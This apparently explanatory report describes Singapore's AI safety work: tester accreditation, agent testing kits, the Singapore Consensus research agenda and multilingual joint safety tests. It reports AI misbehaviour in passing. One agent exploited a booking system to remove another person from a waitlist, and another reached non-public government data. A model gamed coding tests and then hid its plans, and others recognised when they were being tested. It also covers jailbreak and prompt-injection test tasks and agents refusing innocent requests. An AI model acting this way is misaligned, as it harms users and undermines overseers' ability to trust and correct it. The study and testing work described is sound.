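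Public researchers in Singapore have access to some computing power. The national supercomputing centre's ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, and the government plans to add another machine from 2026. At full capacity, ASPIRE 2A+ provides 7,680 chip-hours a day, so a SASH fellow's entire computing budget would equal roughly a day and a half of its output. Safety researchers share the machine with climate modellers, hospitals and many others, but their typical experiments are small enough that a modest allocation would cover many of them.

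### From testing tools to accredited testers

AI assurance is independent testing of a deployed AI product so that buyers and regulators can rely on it. The central organisation for this in Singapore is the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA that started in 2023 and now has more than 250 corporate members. It is named after an earlier government framework for checking AI systems against 11 principles of good governance. The foundation later released Project Moonshot, a free tool that runs standard tests and red-teaming on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) and on products built from them.

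Companies needed more than tools to decide which tests to run on a particular product and how to interpret the results. So in February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The firms tested real products between March and May. More than 30 organisations took part, according to the foundation's *News*.

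The Global AI Assurance Sandbox turned this trial into a continuing programme. By May 2026, testers had examined 30 products from 14 sectors. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) describes the latest 13. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital could ask about treatments and doses. Resaro tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, and AIDX tested a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Vulcan tested a Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

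IMDA drew on these cases for its Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability, published in January 2026. The kit sets out five main risks, suitable types of test for each and how to interpret the results. In April, Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI so that different testers' results can be compared. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) traces the proposal to the kit and the Sandbox. If other countries adopt the standard, Singapore's testers will already know how to meet it.

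The next step was to vet the testers themselves. Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The foundation accredits the firms, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives the criteria:

| What the foundation checks | What a firm has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical ability | That it can perform the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as the starter kit |
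| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Finances | That it can stay in business |
| Operations | That it has the staff and systems to take on work |
| Business scope | That its abilities match what it advertises |

The programme opened on 14 October 2026 with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Four of them had carried out nine of the Sandbox's latest 13 tests, so the foundation already knew most of the firms it accredited. Advai, Ernst & Young and Asenion had also shown interest but were not in the first group. They may have been turned down, may still be applying, or may never have applied.

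Accreditation is free and lasts for 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that firms are accredited for particular kinds of testing, not for every type of AI system (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). A firm that is good at attacking chatbots, for example, may not know how to test a system that approves loans.

On the same day, IMDA and the foundation released another starter kit, for AI agents. A chatbot's answer is usually the thing to test, but an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Ng gave the example of an agent that had to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that looked only at the outcome would have recorded a successful booking. The kit therefore asks testers to do four things:

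1. Identify what could go wrong with this agent, given the tools and data it can reach.
2. Design tests for those risks.
3. Analyse the results together with the logs, which record each tool the agent used, each decision it made and whether it kept to its permissions.
4. Monitor the agent once it is in use, and test it again.

The Singapore AISI contributed to this kit, along with more than 20 companies that use or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The kit is the clearest example so far of the institute's research being used in something businesses can use.

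### Why a company would pay for a test

The number of paid posts usually limits the size of a safety community, and testing firms could create posts without relying on philanthropy if they can find customers. A company that hires an outside tester for its chatbot does so because it lacks the expertise, and without that expertise it can't easily tell a good tester from a bad one, so it may as well pick the cheapest. Careful firms then struggle to charge enough to cover the cost of their work.

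In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung says that many testers may just run public test sets or stock attack prompts against a client's system. He considers this a useful start but argues that a proper test has to fit the product's connected tools, data and likely attackers. Leung's firm sells this more expensive, tailored kind of test and has since gained accreditation, so he has an interest in saying this. His description is still plausible, because public test sets are free and most clients would not be able to tell the two kinds of test apart.

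Accreditation is meant to let buyers rely on the foundation's judgement. The foundation also introduces accredited firms to possible customers, and the starter kits give both sides a shared idea of what a test should include. A small accredited firm might then win a bank contract that would otherwise go to a global consultancy the bank already knows.

However, no general law in Singapore requires companies to buy tests. Demand depends on customers asking for evidence, on regulators of sectors such as finance and health, and on companies' fear of embarrassment. Insurers could also create demand. Teo said in February 2026 that governments and companies had discussed insurance schemes to give AI developers better incentives. If insurers refused to cover untested agents, that might increase demand for testing more than voluntary guidelines would.

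The market is small for now. If each of the Sandbox's 30 tests had occupied two people for six weeks, they would have taken about seven person-years in total, enough work for a few specialist teams. Growth would probably come from repeat testing, because a test result no longer applies once the product's owner switches to a new model.

The foundation also has a potential conflict of interest. It helps write the testing guidance, runs the Sandbox, accredits the testers and finds them clients, and it wants the industry to grow. These roles fit together well while the market is young, but wanting more testers gives the foundation a reason to be lenient with them. The programme's credibility will depend on whether the foundation is willing to refuse to renew the accreditation of firms that do poor work.

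### Product tests and severe risks

A more basic objection to counting this as AI safety capacity is that a company could have all its products tested and learn nothing about severe risks. A firm that checks whether a legal research tool finds the right cases protects the tool's users from bad answers. Researchers who study severe risks want to know whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid, or whether it would deceive its developers to avoid being switched off.

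Statistics explains part of the difference. Suppose a tester sends a product *n* prompts that resemble real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly *3/n*, so the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below that level. For 1,000 prompts, that level is about 0.3%. A shop's chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day might still get 30 wrong, which the shop can probably tolerate. But if an agent could wipe a hospital's records once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to rule that out with similar confidence, and the runs would have to include whatever rare situation triggers the failure.

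Frontier safety researchers therefore rely less on sampling ordinary use and try to draw out a model's worst behaviour, for instance by testing it with its safeguards turned off or examining its internals. A firm testing a bank's chatbot usually can't do either, because the bank rents the model from another company and has no more access than any other customer.

The foundation warns that its assessments do not cover emergent risks, differences between the tested and deployed versions, problems from connecting to other companies' systems, or changes made after the assessment. These omissions are serious for agents, which are built to act on other systems.

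But agents also weaken the objection. In 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Ng cited the incident when he launched the agent kit. Someone who spends a year checking agents' logs for broken permissions learns much of what is needed to investigate such a case. The Sandbox's case studies could also give researchers some evidence from products in use, which published safety research mostly lacks.

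The testing scheme is best seen as a way to train and employ people whose skills overlap with frontier safety research, though it does not do that research itself. An experienced red-teamer at Resaro could move to the state institute or to a group like Neo Research and be useful within weeks. This would help with severe risks only if the new employer had models worth testing and permission to test them thoroughly.

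### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. It covers joint research on AI safety and security, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access (Malay Mail, 2026). The research includes new ways to test how safely models operate in different languages. On access, TechNode Global reports that IMDA, the Singapore AISI and Microsoft plan to explore how governments and infrastructure operators could use frontier models for purposes such as safety testing, and to produce a joint white paper.

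Access became urgent after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and limited its use to selected companies. Those companies could look for their own weaknesses before attackers obtained a similar tool, while others had to wait. IMDA argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences.

Microsoft seems an odd partner for this, since its own models are not among the strongest. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports IMDA's reply that Microsoft has its own large language model and also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. But Microsoft rents out those models after their release, and it presumably needs the developer's consent to give one to a foreign government beforehand. The public accounts of the agreement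 do not specify which models Singapore will receive, or whether testers could turn off the safeguards or publish their findings.

In July, after the United States ordered that foreigners be denied access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier AI and, if so, how the government would secure it. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied in writing that frontier models help with specific purposes such as advanced research and cybersecurity but make up a small part of the demand for AI. It expected export controls and geopolitics to continue to affect access, and planned to work with several providers to avoid depending on one.

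This is a sensible answer for a shipping company or a tax office, because last year's model may do the job nearly as well. It works less well for safety research, because an institute can only find out what the newest model can do by testing it. The institute could do good work for years developing methods on older and open-weight models, but it would often learn of a new danger after the companies and the American and British institutes did.

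The ministry's October agreement with Anthropic covers technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models, as well as training and responsible adoption. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models and that any organisation can apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity users (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

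A technical exchange can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's staff could explain how they built a test or why a result was misleading, and the institute could share failures in Malay or Tamil that an American team would miss. Anthropic's Singapore office is unlikely to add many safety researchers at first, since the 12 jobs it advertised in October were in fields such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance.

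The state also has a financial interest in Anthropic. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC does not run the safety institute, and there is no sign that it has influenced any test. But if the institute found a dangerous flaw in an Anthropic model, publishing it could lower the value of an investment made with the country's reserves. Clear rules on who decides what to publish would protect the institute from suspicion that it withholds findings for financial reasons.

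Singapore's agreement with OpenAI shows that more of the companies' money is going to applied AI, training and wider public access. According to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, OpenAI is committing more than S$300 million to these areas, six times the Digital Trust Centre's grant.

### Why a small state would take part

Singapore does not build the strongest AI models and cannot stop others from building them. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) compares this position to Singapore's place in aviation. Singapore does not own Boeing or Airbus, she says, but it could not run a busy airport without caring how aircraft are built, maintained and directed. Similarly, a country that wants its region to adopt AI widely has to understand the risks and how to reduce them.

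The comparison with aviation is a good argument for checking AI products as companies install and use them, which resembles aircraft maintenance and traffic control. It also helps explain why Singapore has put so much effort into assurance. It applies less well to building frontier models. An airport can turn away a type of aircraft it considers unsafe, and a manufacturer that wants to sell planes will take notice. Singapore could in principle ban a model too, but it is a small market, and its own companies would bear much of the loss. A model that can attack computer networks could also harm Singapore even if no one there had installed it.

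Teo also wants cooperation in Southeast Asia to start with dangers that governments already face, especially abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks. She fears that officials would lose interest in a more theoretical discussion and never build the habit of working together. She is probably right about how to keep ministers engaged, but this approach will tend to delay work on risks that have not yet harmed anyone, including some of the risks that worry safety researchers most. Cybersecurity may be the best common ground, because ministries deal with it every day and it is one of the areas where frontier models are becoming dangerous fastest.

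She also warns that badly aimed rules can give citizens the false impression that the state has protected them. A certificate under her government's own scheme can do the same. If a hospital hires an accredited tester and tells patients that its chatbot has passed, few of them will ask which risks the test did not cover.

Many bodies share responsibility for this work. IMDA leads the institute and signed the Microsoft agreement, while its parent ministry signed the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NTU houses the researchers, and the AI Verify Foundation is responsible for the testers. The Cyber Security Agency advises companies on attacks, the Monetary Authority of Singapore has drafted guidance for banks, and a separate centre studies online harms. In October IMDA set up a taskforce of more than 20 industry leaders and experts to help telecoms and media companies prepare for attacks by frontier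 AI. Its report is due in the first half of 2027.

The government defends spreading the work across agencies on the ground that risks differ between hospitals, banks and transport, and that each needs people who know the field. This is persuasive for products but less so for frontier models. A medical regulator will judge a dosing error better than a general AI office would, but the same frontier model may serve hospitals, banks and attackers, and few people in Singapore can test one thoroughly. If four agencies each hire two of those people, none will have a team that can test a new model thoroughly in the weeks when the results matter most.

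## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

Singapore's government has twice gathered more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff at the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety to agree on which technical problems most need work. Each meeting led to an edition of the Singapore Consensus, which lists those problems and summarises progress on them. Contributors come from both American and Chinese institutions, but the agenda has no budget and is not binding.

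### How the organisers made it

The first exchange took place on 26 April 2025, while ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, was also meeting in Singapore. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the joint declaration at the government AI summit in Paris that February, and the next summit, in India, was not due until 2026. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan the exchange, said Paris had left a false impression of disagreement about AI safety (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

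Eight scientists wrote the first draft: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, a Canadian AI institute; Tegmark; and Luke Ong of NTU. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments then backed, and on research agendas that companies, academics and the British institute had already published. Every participant received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The Singapore Consensus*, on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. They could finish it that quickly presumably because most of the content already existed.

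Participants came from 11 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none worked for a large Chinese AI company.

That changed at the second exchange, in May 2026, when people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed. The planning committee grew from eight members to 14, five of them from Chinese organisations. It also gained Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that leading American AI companies set up. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the new edition in July, with participants from 13 countries. Neither list of contributors includes DeepSeek or any American federal agency.

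Hosting suits Singapore's strategy. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Josephine Teo told the second exchange that Singapore would not try to compete with larger countries on spending or scale. It wants a reputation for trustworthiness instead, and a document that both Chinese and American scientists put their names to helps with that, whether or not it changes any research.

### The problems in the 2025 edition

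The Singapore Consensus sorts research problems into three groups: assessing a system's risks, building the system, and monitoring it after release. It covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, not policy research.

Risk assessment suffers from poor measurement. A model may have learned the quirks of a test, it may do well in the laboratory but not in real use, or a test of "deception" may measure something else. Song and colleagues wanted a science of measurement that would make results precise and repeatable. They also recommended uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system's help. Letting outsiders test a company's model creates further risks. Thieves could steal an auditor's copy of the model, and a developer who sees the auditor's questions can train the model to pass. Ideally, auditors could test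 a model without holding a copy of it or showing the developer their questions.

The first problem in building trustworthy systems is specifying what the system should do. In one case, a model asked to write working code wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. Open-weight models pose another problem because anyone can retrain them. In 2025, a user could often undo the best protections with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material. Researchers also need ways to verify a finished system, for instance by examining its internals for signs of deception.

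After an AI system is released, someone has to be able to notice problems and intervene. Turning a system off can be complicated. If it is driving a car, for example, another system has to take over first. A longer-term problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is to have two strong models argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can spot the errors. Websites will also need to check the identity of AI agents that try to use them.

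The Singapore Consensus maps the field competently but contains little that would surprise a specialist. A student in Jakarta or a science ministry new to the subject would get more from it than an established laboratory would.

### What the 2026 edition changed

Bengio and colleagues kept the three groups and added a fourth, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented.

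| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph at the end of the control chapter | A chapter of its own, which also takes over the monitoring of AI across society |
| Open-weight models | Part of the section on robustness | A separate section |
| AI agents | Scattered remarks on identity and on agents interacting | Three new sections and a companion report on managing their risks |
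| Models that notice they are being tested | A remark in a section on the theory of agents | A priority for evaluation research |
| Companies' use of AI to build and oversee AI | No section | A priority, under both control and resilience |
| Science of measurement | A separate section | No section, though some of the content survives under benchmarking |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Under interpretability | Under control |
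| Designs with mathematical guarantees | Sections under both design and verification | One section, which calls current methods impractical for frontier models |
| Off switches | A separate topic | A principle in the companion report |
| Model editing, anti-copying methods, corrigibility, model organisms | A topic each | No topic of their own |

Most of the additions respond to events. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Preventing misuse is therefore not enough. Companies that make DNA to order also have to screen for dangerous sequences, and software maintainers have to fix flaws faster than attackers using AI can exploit them.

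The new emphasis on models that recognise tests also stems from a finding by Apollo Research, a British testing organisation. A Claude 4.6 model recognised its tests so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well its behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Neo Research's work on Chinese models in Singapore addresses the same problem.

A year of research has changed the assessment of some earlier topics. For open-weight models, the evidence now favours filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. In one experiment, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning hazardous biology as methods applied after training did. The earlier edition presented interpretability as a unique way to assess what happens inside a model, but Bengio and colleagues now think it is unclear how much practical value it adds over simpler methods.

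The deletions are harder to interpret because the Singapore Consensus does not explain them. Corrigibility research looks for ways to build systems that accept correction and shutdown. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to see whether a safety method detects it. In 2025 Song and colleagues cited a survey that found too little work on model organisms. A year later the topic no longer had its own section. Researchers may have filled the gap, or the section may have been cut to save space. A funder starting a four-year doctoral programme on a listed priority would want to know why a topic was dropped.

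The later edition also leaves out a passage on how much experts disagree about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition quoted the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts considered this implausible in the next several years while others thought it likely. Bengio and colleagues still consider current AI abilities insufficient for loss of control, but they write with more urgency. New evidence partly justifies the change, but a consensus document is more useful when it also reports where experts disagree.

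### The case for sharing with a rival

Both editions argue that competing companies and countries have "areas of mutual interest" in safety research. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general. A serious AI accident could likewise damage every developer's business, and a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at national borders.

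The argument comes down to comparing two quantities. Let *b* be the harm that a company or country avoids when its rival uses a safety method, and *c* the competitive or military advantage that it gives up by handing the method over. Sharing is worthwhile when

*b > c*

and the claim is that *c* is close to zero for some kinds of research. The two editions define these areas differently. For Song and colleagues, they were results that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. Bengio and colleagues require only that collaboration has minimal downside. This is easier to satisfy, because a result can be harmless to share without giving anyone much reason to share it.

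The editions base much of this argument on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Several of its authors, including Bengio, also contributed to the Consensus, so it isn't independent support, but it gives useful historical cases. For example, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks made Soviet weapons less likely to go off by mistake without making them more powerful, and American engineers could explain them without revealing how their own weapons worked.

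Bucknall and colleagues also warn that joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They conclude that methods for verifying what an AI developer has done, and shared protocols, may be suitable for cooperation, a much narrower range of work than the whole agenda.

### Which problems fit the argument

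Incident reporting fits well because a company can describe how an agent escaped from a test environment without publishing its training methods, and others can then check their own environments for the same weakness. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the aviation comparison on 28 October 2026, when he proposed a small pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). But airlines and manufacturers share information partly because international rules require governments to investigate serious accidents. An AI company that volunteers a near miss may face a lawsuit or a product delay, so *c* is not always small for the company, even though it is small for society.

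Filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data are an even clearer case, since no legitimate developer gains from such material. Bengio and colleagues put filters for bioweapons material in the same category. Bioweapons filters need more care, because an attacker could use a detailed list of the documents worth removing as a reading list.

Verification tools like the one SASH's device demonstrates fit the Consensus if they only provide information. Song and colleagues also discussed hardware that could block unauthorised computations. Such a chip would give power to whoever controls the authorisations, and a Chinese laboratory has no reason to accept such a chip from an American manufacturer. The 2026 edition concentrates on proof and doesn't repeat the proposal to block computations.

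On testing for dangerous abilities, Song and colleagues thought that a country might gladly warn others about a model that criminals could misuse, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. A good method shows how to get better performance out of a model, and testing models for abilities related to biological or nuclear weapons can reveal what a government knows about those weapons.

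Much of the research on building systems is hard for rivals to share because it also improves products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a standard example of a safety technique that did this. Reducing false statements also improves products, as does making agents reliable, which Bengio and colleagues promote partly because unreliability is holding back sales and adoption. The commercial benefit gives a company a good reason to do the research, but an equally good reason to keep the results secret. The 2026 edition gives agents much more space, which moves part of the agenda away from the research that rivals can most easily share.

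Scalable oversight may be the most awkward problem on the list because it could help people control very capable systems but also encourage developers to build systems that nobody can monitor directly. Bengio and colleagues warn about this risk and about using safety to justify research that brings no net safety benefit.

Even when results cost nothing to share, somebody must first pay for the research. Suppose a method for detecting agents that hide their actions costs US$3 million to develop and would save each of two rivals US$2 million in expected losses. Neither would develop it alone, although together they would save US$4 million. Mutual interest can explain why companies exchange results they already have, but producing new ones takes a joint fund or a government willing to pay.

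### What the agenda has changed so far

The best evidence of influence would be a funder naming the Consensus in a call for proposals, or a laboratory saying it took up a problem because of the list. The 2026 edition, a natural place to report such successes, describes a year of technical progress in detail but credits no grant, project or programme to the 2025 edition. That is only weak evidence that none existed, since a research agenda may have seemed the wrong place to mention them.

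A rise in research on the listed problems would also be weak evidence that the Singapore Consensus had influenced the field, because the Consensus took those problems from agendas that researchers were already following. SASH, for example, works on verification and evaluation, which are both on the list. But Plueckebaum contributed to both editions, and three more people from SASH and Neo Research joined him in 2026, so any influence may have run as much from SASH to the list as the other way.

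The agenda may have had more effect on Singapore's practical guidance. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including limiting their access to what they need, keeping auditable records, and making sure people can interrupt them. IMDA helped organise the exchange and, three months after the report appeared, released its testing kit for agents, which also includes checks of permissions and logs. IMDA probably carried some ideas from the report into the kit, although both also drew on existing company practice.

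Singapore's ministers have made a similar case abroad. On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on ties with China that countries could find common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting even if they regulate AI differently (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan suggested a United Nations framework convention on AI safeguards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports his view that scientific cooperation could come first, even while governments disagree about rules. Singapore can cite the exchange as a working example, whether or not it inspired these proposals.

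Agreement among scientists has not yet brought the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, into the same declaration. In September, Singapore joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for international oversight of frontier AI. Singapore was initially the only Asian country to join, and neither power took part, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The two were holding their own talks at the time.

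### Commitment, attendance and money

Critics could object that a list this broad is easy to agree with. Song and colleagues tried to include the topics that researchers suggested, and contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's participation does not commit OpenAI to anything. It is also easier to add a topic than to argue for cutting a colleague's. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where parties recognise shared views or pursue the same goals separately, from collaboration, where they do the work together. By that definition, the Consensus is coordination, and the joint tests between state institutes are collaboration.

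The organisers have partly answered this objection. The 2026 edition highlights the most urgent work in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, but that still leaves about 35 priorities, with no ranking across the areas. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to prioritise them. This is a serious limitation in a document meant to set priorities, because a funder with S$10 million could use it to identify respectable projects but would still have to decide which to fund first.

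Attendance is another weak point. It appears to be by invitation, and neither edition explains how the organisers chose participants. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials present the Consensus as a common language that could help ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, coordinate research and regulation. It would serve that purpose better if the other members had helped write it, but no government or university from elsewhere in Southeast Asia appears on either list of contributors.

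The organisers reply that the document is unfinished and open to comment. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* invites views from researchers everywhere, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they wrote in English and that contributors came from only some parts of the world. But commenting on a draft gives people less influence than helping to write it. Who contributes can also affect the content. The 2026 edition adds a reasonable paragraph on the value of independent testing firms and certification schemes. However, the edition's contributors include staff of IMDA and of three firms that the AI Verify Foundation has since accredited, so not everyone who approved the paragraph was disinterested.

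The exchange provides no funding, but its organisers want to persuade others to do so. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* argues that cooperation would help countries make the most of limited resources. A shared list can help a little by showing a small institute what others consider important. Preventing duplication, however, would require a record of who is working on each problem and which problems nobody has taken up, and neither edition includes one.

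More research may not be the most urgent need. Bengio and colleagues write that some prominent incidents of the past year involved dangers that researchers had understood for years and knew how to reduce, but that market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. They therefore ask governments for stronger policies and for rules that make developers disclose more. For failures like these, a regulator with the power to require existing methods would help more than another research grant.

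## Testing AI systems in Asian languages

AI models are often less safe in other languages than in English, and market incentives have not fully fixed this. Developers usually first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns English well and dozens of other languages less well. They then train it for safety, mostly in English, by showing it harmful requests with suitable refusals and rewarding it for safe answers. The model may therefore understand a request in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, for help with fraud without having learned to refuse it.

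Some safety training carries over between languages because a model represents an idea such as fraud in partly the same way in each. The transfer is weaker when the model has seen little text in a language or when speakers express a bad intention indirectly. Models also split text into short units called tokens, and an uncommon script can produce long, unfamiliar strings of them. A separate filter designed to catch harmful requests in English may miss the same requests in Thai.

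*S-Eval* (2024) compared ten models in four languages and found that they were less safe in languages with less available text. Three closed models were more consistent than the open ones. Research has been slow to cover the languages in which people use AI, a gap that *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) calls persistent.

Language testing suits Asian institutes unusually well. It depends more on native speakers than on computing power or early access to frontier models, both of which the region mostly lacks. The Lao government has a reason to find Lao-speaking testers, even though a company with few paying customers in Laos has little reason to hire them. Language testing is also uncontroversial among governments that disagree about how to regulate AI.

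### How the institutes run a joint test

Much of this work happens through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024. According to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and chose Britain as coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although the network has tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu.

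The network's second and third joint tests covered several languages. Every member except the United States appears on the list of participants for both, and the procedure was much the same:

1. The institutes choose the risks and collect English tasks, mostly from public test sets.
2. People and translation software translate the tasks, and native speakers check them.
3. The Singapore AISI runs the tasks in every language, using the free testing tool Project Moonshot. Other institutes sometimes repeat part of the test with a different setup.
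4. Another AI model, the automated judge, grades the results.
5. Each institute has people grade the results in one to three languages, using a shared guide. If a person disagrees with the automated judge, the person's grade counts.

Running all the tests in one place keeps the technical conditions similar, but the human graders still differ from language to language. If the Korean grader is stricter than the French one, the scores could differ between languages even if the model performs equally well in both.

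### Ten languages and two chat models

The network published its first account of the multilingual test in February 2025. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that Josephine Teo presented it as joint work with Japan. But Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Britain as a third leader.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The test used 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The institutes translated all or some of the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large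 and Gemma 2, and counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but the report does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The languages with weaker safeguards included Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the gap.

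Some results differed more by language than the averages did. On jailbreaking, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages, trailing the best by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A disagreement rate of 19% is larger than the typical gap in safety between languages, so an institute that relied on the judge alone could find a gap that did not exist or miss a real one.

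Translation also caused problems. The Canadian institute graded Cantonese answers to prompts that it had adapted for Hong Kong. One prompt concerned copyright in *The Waste Land*, but T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the graders could not treat the request as an infringement there. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting each prompt to the local culture and law. This makes the test more realistic, but it makes results harder to compare because the questions then differ somewhat between languages.

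### Agents in nine languages

The third test moved from chatbots to agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, which was done in nine languages, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The test added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

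Each agent received 156 tasks per language and simulated tools for doing them. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could easily send private information to the wrong person. The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. English came out slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but it led only with the larger model.

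These figures are low partly because an agent could fail without causing harm. It also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks. Some of the translated tools were also faulty. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the agent could fail without an error of judgement.

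The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 percentage points in either direction. A 2-point difference between languages amounts to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

They used two automated judges instead of one, and kept the judges' grades off the human graders' main sheets so the grades would not influence them. One judge disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders, so a single correction for leniency would not fix the results.

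### The Singapore–South Korea test of data leaks

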